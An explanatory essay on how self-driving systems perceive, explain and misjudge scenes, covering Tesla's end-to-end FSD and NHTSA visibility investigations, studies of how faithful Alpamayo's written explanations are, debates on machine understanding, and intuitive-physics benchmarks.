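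Tesla moved to this design with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla has not published the network's structure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the older system remains. Problems with signals continued after the change. NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations in October 2025, and the violations seemed to occur most often at intersections.

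### What investigators lose

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's system produced a label and a predicted path for Herzberg at each moment. Those outputs also made it clear which rules needed fixing.

By default, an end-to-end network does not output object labels or predictions of what objects will do. It turns camera images into a driving path through millions of intermediate numbers, none of which has to mean "bicycle" or "about to cross". If a car using such a network hit a pedestrian, its records might show that it had planned to drive straight on. They would not show whether the network had missed her, mistaken her for something harmless, or detected her correctly and predicted that she would stop, and these errors may need different repairs.

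Investigators could still test the network by removing the pedestrian from the recorded images, running the same software on them, and seeing whether the planned path changed. If it didn't, her presence had made no difference to the path. But they would need the original recordings and the exact version of the software, which the company controls. The test would also show only what influenced the car, not how the network labeled her, because it never produced a label.

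Designers can add outputs that name objects, and they need outputs like these to draw other road users on the car's screen. The driving path does not have to depend on these outputs. If a network has one branch for the display and another for the path, the display branch could miss a parked van that the car steers around, or draw a traffic light where the moon is without affecting the path. A video of the screen is therefore weaker evidence about an end-to-end car than about a car whose planner uses the displayed objects.

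NHTSA seems to want both kinds of record. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, the agency asks for recreations of what the screen would have shown and drawings of the system's planned path with the relevant road users.

Other data from the car can answer simpler questions, such as whether Autopilot was on. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. Knowing that Autopilot was on doesn't explain why they stopped. If false braking was the reason, these crashes were far worse than anything NHTSA found in its phantom-braking investigation.

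### Explanations in words

Some recent driving models generate written explanations for their driving decisions. Alpamayo-R1, for example, takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent movement. A vision-language model first generates a short explanation, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." A second component then generates the car's path, using the explanation as one of its inputs.

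NVIDIA hopes that reasoning will help with scenes too rare to learn by copying. A model with no wardrobes in its training data may still infer that the car should stop for a large solid object in its lane. NVIDIA reports that, in its own tests, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulations where the car followed the model's decisions, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These figures are relative, so a car that used to leave the road in 20 runs out of 1,000 would still do so in 13.

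The quality of the explanations depends on the examples used in training. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, earlier collections often gave vague advice to be cautious, or irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some explanations were written with access to the whole video, so they referred to events that hadn't happened yet. Training on such examples could teach a model to mention things it cannot see. NVIDIA built its own collection, which links each decision to evidence visible at the time. It then trained the model further to improve the explanations and make the paths agree with them, and reports a 37 per cent gain in agreement.

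*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1's reasoning as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards". Manalu and colleagues tested whether this is true of four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the images the same and changed the model's explanation, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the road was clear. Then they measured how far the planned path moved.

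A path might move a little after any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of meaning = shift after changed meaning − shift after paraphrase

In an invented example, reversing the decision moves the path by 0.6 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, so the change in meaning accounts for 0.2 metres. Blanking the cameras moves the path by 4 metres, so the effect of meaning is 5 per cent as large. In the actual tests, changes in meaning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras, across all the models and sets of driving scenes.

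The researchers also edited the images to remove objects that a model had named as reasons for its decision, along with their shadows and reflections. They then ran the model again to see whether its explanation and path changed. For Alpamayo-R1, they did this with 164 objects. Overall, they concluded that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving.

Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that the effect of almost any other change would look small beside it. Partly ignoring a sentence that the cameras contradict may also be sensible. If the text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, a weak connection between the text and the driving could prevent a needless stop. The comparison with NVIDIA's claim is imperfect because Manalu and colleagues describe the Alpamayo-R1 they tested as lacking the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA credits with improving agreement between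 the two. Alpamayo-1.5 did have such training, but it showed the same general pattern.

The weak connection between a system's written explanations and its driving is a serious drawback for crash investigators. Uber's labels were often wrong, but they affected an object's predicted path according to known rules. A written explanation can describe the scene accurately and still have had little effect on what the car did.

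Neither the NVIDIA results nor these experiments measure how often driving models invent or miss objects. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) comes closer to the billboard problem. It tests whether models such as Alpamayo-1.5, given sixteen images from four cameras at four moments, can distinguish objects that affect the driving from "dormant" ones that are visible but irrelevant. Weedman's stop sign should count as dormant, but a model that recognised every object in the scene could still get this wrong.

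### Detecting poor visibility

All these designs need to distinguish an empty road from a road the cameras can't see. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a car in the lane ahead, and the network detects such a car 99 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 30 per cent of the time in heavy glare. If it detects nothing, the chance that a car is there drops to about 0.25 per cent in clear weather, but only to about 15 per cent in glare. The network's output is the same in both cases, so the system needs a separate way to detect when its view is unreliable. An occupancy grid can mark cells as unknown instead of empty, but only if the software detects that the cameras have no useful view of them.

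Training a network to copy human drivers may make this harder. A driver can sometimes see a car through glare that washes out the camera image. The recording then pairs a white image with the driver's response to something the image doesn't show. Since most drivers keep driving through glare, the network could learn to do the same. It is unknown whether this happens in Tesla's system.

In two of the Smart Summon crashes, snow blocked some or all of the forward cameras' view, the system didn't detect this, and the cars drove into parked vehicles. The app's users could see the obstruction in the camera picture but didn't stop the cars. Tesla released four updates in January 2025 to improve detection of blocked cameras.

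The same problem on public roads led NHTSA to open PE24031 in October 2024, a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed it and replaced it with a more detailed engineering analysis, EA26002. Both documents are titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). They list nine crashes, one of them fatal. The number of cars under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

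Tesla introduced software to detect poor visibility when it began removing radar in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the cameras' poor view or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The total may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all such crashes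 consistently.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also claimed, according to NHTSA's summary, that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw readings from the camera sensor, which can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. That could help with glare, unless the light is strong enough to saturate the sensor. It would help much less with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

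In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to warn the driver in those it can. It also asked for the thresholds that trigger the warning and the numbers of false alarms and misses. A more sensitive warning would miss fewer cases, but drivers learn to ignore frequent warnings. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

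The agency is also interested in drivers' expectations. Its letter cites a post in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had until 12 August to respond, and no response is publicly known. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

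## Whether the errors show a lack of understanding

Some researchers think that an error like stopping for a billboard has a deeper cause than a weak sensor or a badly chosen rule. In their view, the car does not understand what it is looking at, and no list of repairs will change that. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An alert driver does not slow down for the moon, because she knows what traffic lights are and where they stand.
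2. A driving system sometimes takes the moon for a traffic light.
3. The system therefore lacks that knowledge.
4. Roads keep producing new situations that call for knowledge of this kind.
5. A car therefore cannot drive safely without a general understanding of the world.

### Who makes the argument

Few people set out all five steps in one place, though the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closest. *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) introduces the problem with what is evidently Andy Weedman's billboard. Her earlier essay in The Next Web, *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), gives the rest of the argument. People decide almost at once to drive over a paper bag, steer round broken glass or keep going towards a flock of pigeons, which will fly off. Mitchell calls this common sense and doubts that more training data or explicit rules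 will give it to a car.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses on step 4. In an essay in Communications of the ACM, he cites a driverless car stuck in concrete and writes that "there's always something new", however much data the developers use. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he blames the way neural networks handle outliers, meaning cases unlike their training data. Language models often get large multiplications wrong because no training set can include them all, while a calculator follows a rule that works for any numbers. On this view, a network that has learned traffic lights from examples has no rule to apply when a low yellow moon appears.

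Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, supports step 3 most directly. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that the AI in a car cannot "understand" a situation, its context or the unseen factors a person would consider. In her latest interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she emphasizes unpredictability more. She says a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and calls neural networks nondeterministic by design. This describes most perception networks poorly. Language models vary because their software usually picks words partly at random, whereas a perception network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image. A car can still be hard to predict because it never receives exactly the same image twice.

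In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes a delivery lorry parked facing uphill outside his house, with a nine-foot load hanging out beyond it. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it until it stopped. He writes that any human driver would have realised the lorry was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote operator directed it to. Brooks could not see what the car had detected, so it may have missed the load, or detected it and planned badly.

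Brooks doesn't seem to accept step 5, at least for taxis. He thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding, and that its profitability will depend on how often people have to intervene. If he is right, a taxi company can hire people to supply the understanding its cars lack.

That arrangement broke down in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left traffic signals dark and stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions. According to Waymo's explanation, which Brooks quotes, its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation, and these piled up. If this account is accurate, the cars had the relevant knowledge but there were too few staff to answer their requests, so the episode is weak evidence for step 3.

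### A missing part for each error

Each of the best-documented errors has a narrower explanation than a lack of general understanding. A map of signals or a check on apparent size would have kept a system from taking the moon for a traffic light. A radar that measured height well could have distinguished bridges from lorries. Uber's software needed to keep a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system for finding rare failures and training on them.

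Some errors that seem to require an understanding of physics also have simple repairs. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn because it expected an oncoming car to turn, and the oncoming car hit it. According to Cummings, that car was going too fast to turn. Suppose it was travelling at 18 metres per second (40 mph) and the turn had a radius of 10 metres. The sideways acceleration would have been

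v² / r = 18² / 10 = 32 m/s²

which is 3.3 g, more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. Software that checked this formula would have rejected the prediction without understanding anything about cars.

Another Cruise crash, in March 2023, fits the engineering reading less well. The car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cummings reports that a faulty model used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended, and rejected lidar data that had correctly detected it. The car already had the right measurement, so another sensor might not have helped. A person would probably not trust an assumed length over a bus in plain view. An engineer could reply that this error also has a specific repair, giving direct measurements priority over assumptions. But radar echoes from bridges are also direct measurements, so the rule would need exceptions.

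A more general objection is that engineers usually find the missing part only after the error. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that rare events are too numerous to ignore as a group. Such an event can be just a combination of ordinary features that the system was not trained on. For instance, data collected only in fair weather may contain nobody in a yellow raincoat. Tech Brew (2026) reports that experts consider it inefficient to rely only on training cars for each obscure situation.

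The seriousness of this objection depends on how many kinds of scene each repair covers. Suppose there are a million kinds of strange scene, and a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles. It will then meet a strange scene of some kind once every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet will have met about 10,000 strange scenes, nearly all of different kinds. If each repair covers only one kind, repairing the errors in all these scenes will deal with only about 1 per cent of the kinds, and the cars will meet unrepaired kinds almost as often as before.

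Now suppose each repair also works for 99 related kinds. The million kinds then form 10,000 groups, and a car meets something from any given group once in 100 million miles. After the same distance, the share of groups that the fleet has met at least once is

1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63

The repairs now cover 63 per cent of the kinds, and after 500 million miles they would cover more than 99 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that finding errors one at a time can work well or hardly at all, depending on whether a repair for one scene also helps with others.

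### What a failure shows about knowledge

Step 3 is an inference from what a system did to what it knows. Firestone (2020) warns in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that this inference is often mistaken. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, while performance is how it behaves when a task calls for that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies know unsupported objects fall, and that they may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

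Firestone recommends removing such constraints before drawing conclusions about a machine. In one experiment, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the patch became slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks fell gradually on the same patches, which suggested that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. But the experimenters had chosen the patches using people's responses. When another team chose patches using the networks' responses, the networks' accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

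The moon error may involve a similar constraint. A closed-set classifier without a category for the moon cannot output "moon", but its internal activations may still differ between moons and signals. Tesla could test this by training a small classifier on those activations alone. If it separated moons from signals in new images, the original network would already have encoded the difference but lacked a label for the moon, though it might still encode nothing about what signals are for.

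Some failures persist after researchers remove the obvious constraints. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks of a common type did little better than chance, although the images were simple and the only answers were "same" and "different". On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real lack of competence in those networks, and notes that a different design later solved the task by inefficient brute force.

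Firestone's argument weakens step 3 but does much less to reassure a pedestrian, because knowledge that never affects the brakes doesn't protect anyone. He is comparing human and machine minds, and he treats engineering as a separate question.

Firestone also cites the retraining that shifted networks from texture to shape, as a sign that they can use shape when their environment requires it. This example seems weaker than the case of the babies, who had their knowledge before the test, because the networks changed only when training changed their weights. It shows that a network of this design can learn to use shape, not that the earlier network knew about shape. A car with frozen weights has to drive with what it has already learned.

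Inferring knowledge from success is also unreliable. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about an interview with Brooks, reports his view that a person who performs one sophisticated task can probably do many others, but that this doesn't hold for machines. A car that has stopped correctly at a million red lights can stop at lights like those, but it may not be able to work out what to do when a police officer waves it through.

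Step 1 may also overestimate people. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. The driver in step 1 is alert, whereas the airline officer who mistook Venus for an aircraft had just woken from a nap. Brooks's claim about "any human driver" is similarly generous, since some people would probably have tried to squeeze past the lorry too. Occasional absurd errors are therefore compatible with understanding, though this doesn't show that cars understand traffic lights.

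### Following an object and knowing what it is

People can keep track of an object without knowing what it is. In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that a person keeps an "object file" for each object they are watching, a temporary record that they update as the object moves or changes. In their experiments, people briefly saw letters inside separate frames. The letters disappeared, the frames moved, and then a letter appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had appeared in that same frame before than if it had appeared in a different one, which suggests that they still linked the letter to its frame after the frame had moved.

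An object file depends mainly on continuous position and movement, not on a label. Someone can therefore take a distant shape for a bird, then for a plane, and still see it as one thing. A track in a driving system serves much the same purpose. Uber's rule in effect started a new file whenever the label changed, so the system did lack a stable representation of Elaine Herzberg. But people had written that rule by hand, so it provides little evidence about what networks can learn.

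Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, found that infants have expectations about how objects persist and move. In one experiment, infants saw an object go behind one screen and an object come out from behind another, with nothing crossing the gap between them. Their looking times suggested that they inferred two objects, as if they expected a single object to move along a continuous path. Spelke counts such expectations as part of what she calls core knowledge, which is either innate or develops very early. Looking times are indirect evidence, because an infant may just find one display more interesting. Experimenters reduce this problem by first showing similar scenes until the infants are used to them.

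### Testing networks with impossible videos

Researchers have adapted the infant experiments for networks. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden. One part of V-JEPA converts video into lists of numbers that describe its content, and another predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. After training, the researchers used it to predict the next few frames of a new video and measured

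surprise = distance between the predicted numbers and the actual numbers

Each test used two nearly identical videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts. V-JEPA passed if the impossible video produced the higher surprise score, so guessing would score 50 per cent. It averaged 98 per cent on a collection called IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 per cent on two others. A smaller version was much better than untrained networks at detecting objects that vanished, but on at least one collection it showed no clear advantage for collisions, colour changes, gravity or solid objects passing through each other.

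V-JEPA also matched or beat people recruited online on a separate set of IntPhys videos. Both the model and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind something. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video scored above chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects. This is evidence against Mitchell's view that machines need the right innate knowledge, though only for a few simple expectations.

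Later that year, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, many with a moving camera. The researchers grouped the videos in fours so that a network could not pass by picking out an odd-looking object. In one group, a ball rolls down a path. It can go straight on only if the path is clear, and it can change direction only if there is a brick in the way. The researchers withheld the answers for a final set of 344 videos so that developers could not train on them. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

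| Observer | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on the first test but only 54.7 per cent on the second. If the 344 videos were independent, guessing would usually score between about 45 and 55 per cent, so V-JEPA's second result could be luck. V-JEPA 2 and Gemini scored slightly above that range, but the videos come in matched groups, so guessing could produce a wider range of scores than this calculation suggests.

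Firestone's warning applies here too, because the networks got less information than people did. Before the test, people watched ten normal videos, which the language-based models could not do. Some of the predictive networks could process only 16 frames at a time, or about one frame every 0.6 seconds when spread over a ten-second video, which makes a fast-moving ball hard to follow. Some of the gap may therefore come from short memory rather than missing expectations. But Bordes and colleagues also favored the networks on the main set by reporting each one's best result from several runs.

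These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests in its title that training on more video may not be enough.

### What a pass would mean for a car

A network that passed IntPhys 2 would be better prepared for some driving errors than for others. Jordan Nelson's screen showed thirteen traffic lights that appeared and vanished one after another, which should surprise anything with an infant's expectations about objects. Weedman's billboard doesn't violate those expectations, because it stayed in place as a solid panel should. To ignore the stop sign pictured on it, a car needs to know the social convention that drivers must obey a real stop sign but not a picture of one, which infants don't know either.

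The usual scoring also sets an easier task than driving does. The network passes if its surprise score is higher for the impossible video than for the matched possible one, even by a tiny margin. A car's system has only one scene and no matched version to compare it with, so its designers would have to set a threshold for surprise and trade false alarms against misses. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a high score would indicate only that something was wrong, and the system would still need another way to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on.

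Mitchell expected that someone would eventually train a program to pass infant tests without the general intelligence that lets infants pass them. V-JEPA does not fully match that prediction, because nobody trained it on these tests. But its drop from 98 to 55 per cent supports her broader point that passing one test may not show a general ability.

A car could fail the tests and still be safe. A conventional tracker keeps a record of a pedestrian behind a van because engineers programmed it to, regardless of what the car's vision network has learned about hidden objects.

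### Whether one repair prevents other errors

The two interpretations differ on what should happen after an error is corrected. If each error has its own cause, teaching the system not to mistake the moon for a traffic light may leave most of its other confusions unchanged. But if the correction brings the system closer to knowing what traffic signals are, it should also prevent confusions that nobody trained it to avoid.

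To test this, researchers could collect clips of other things that a car might take for a traffic light, such as the sun, a round yellow balloon, a restaurant sign and a lorry carrying signals. The developers would repair the moon error without using these clips. The researchers would then calculate

transfer = 1 − (errors after the repair / errors before it)

If the car misread 80 clips before the repair and 78 afterwards, transfer would be 0.025. If it misread 20 afterwards, transfer would be 0.75. The researchers would also need to test the car on real signals, because software that ignored every traffic light would score a perfect 1.

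The kinds of clips on which a system improves matter as much as the number. Adding labelled pictures of the moon might help only with the moon. The check on apparent size should also rule out the sun, but not the real signals carried by the lorry. To improve on the lorry as well, a system would have to use something closer to what signals are for.

In experiments on image networks, none of which was driving a car, the benefits of training sometimes extended beyond the cases it targeted and sometimes barely did. Hein and colleagues tested noise training, and its benefit carried over to house numbers but hardly to look-alikes. Firestone cites research in which training on blurred and colour-distorted pictures also led networks to classify by shape, a wider benefit than one might expect. Alcorn and colleagues tried training on difficult poses, which carried over little to other objects.

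High transfer would undermine step 5 by showing that engineers can prevent whole families of errors without general understanding. It would not prove that a car understands the road, since a lidar sensor can prevent errors about painted walls in any city without understanding what a wall is. Low transfer after many different repairs would support Mitchell and Marcus on the practical question, even if Firestone is right that the networks have learned more than their performance shows.

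A carmaker could run this test with its own recordings, but it would have a strong incentive to train on the clips. An outside body would therefore have to keep the clips secret, much as Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers to their final set. It would also need to replace the clips after each round, since a car could record them during the test.
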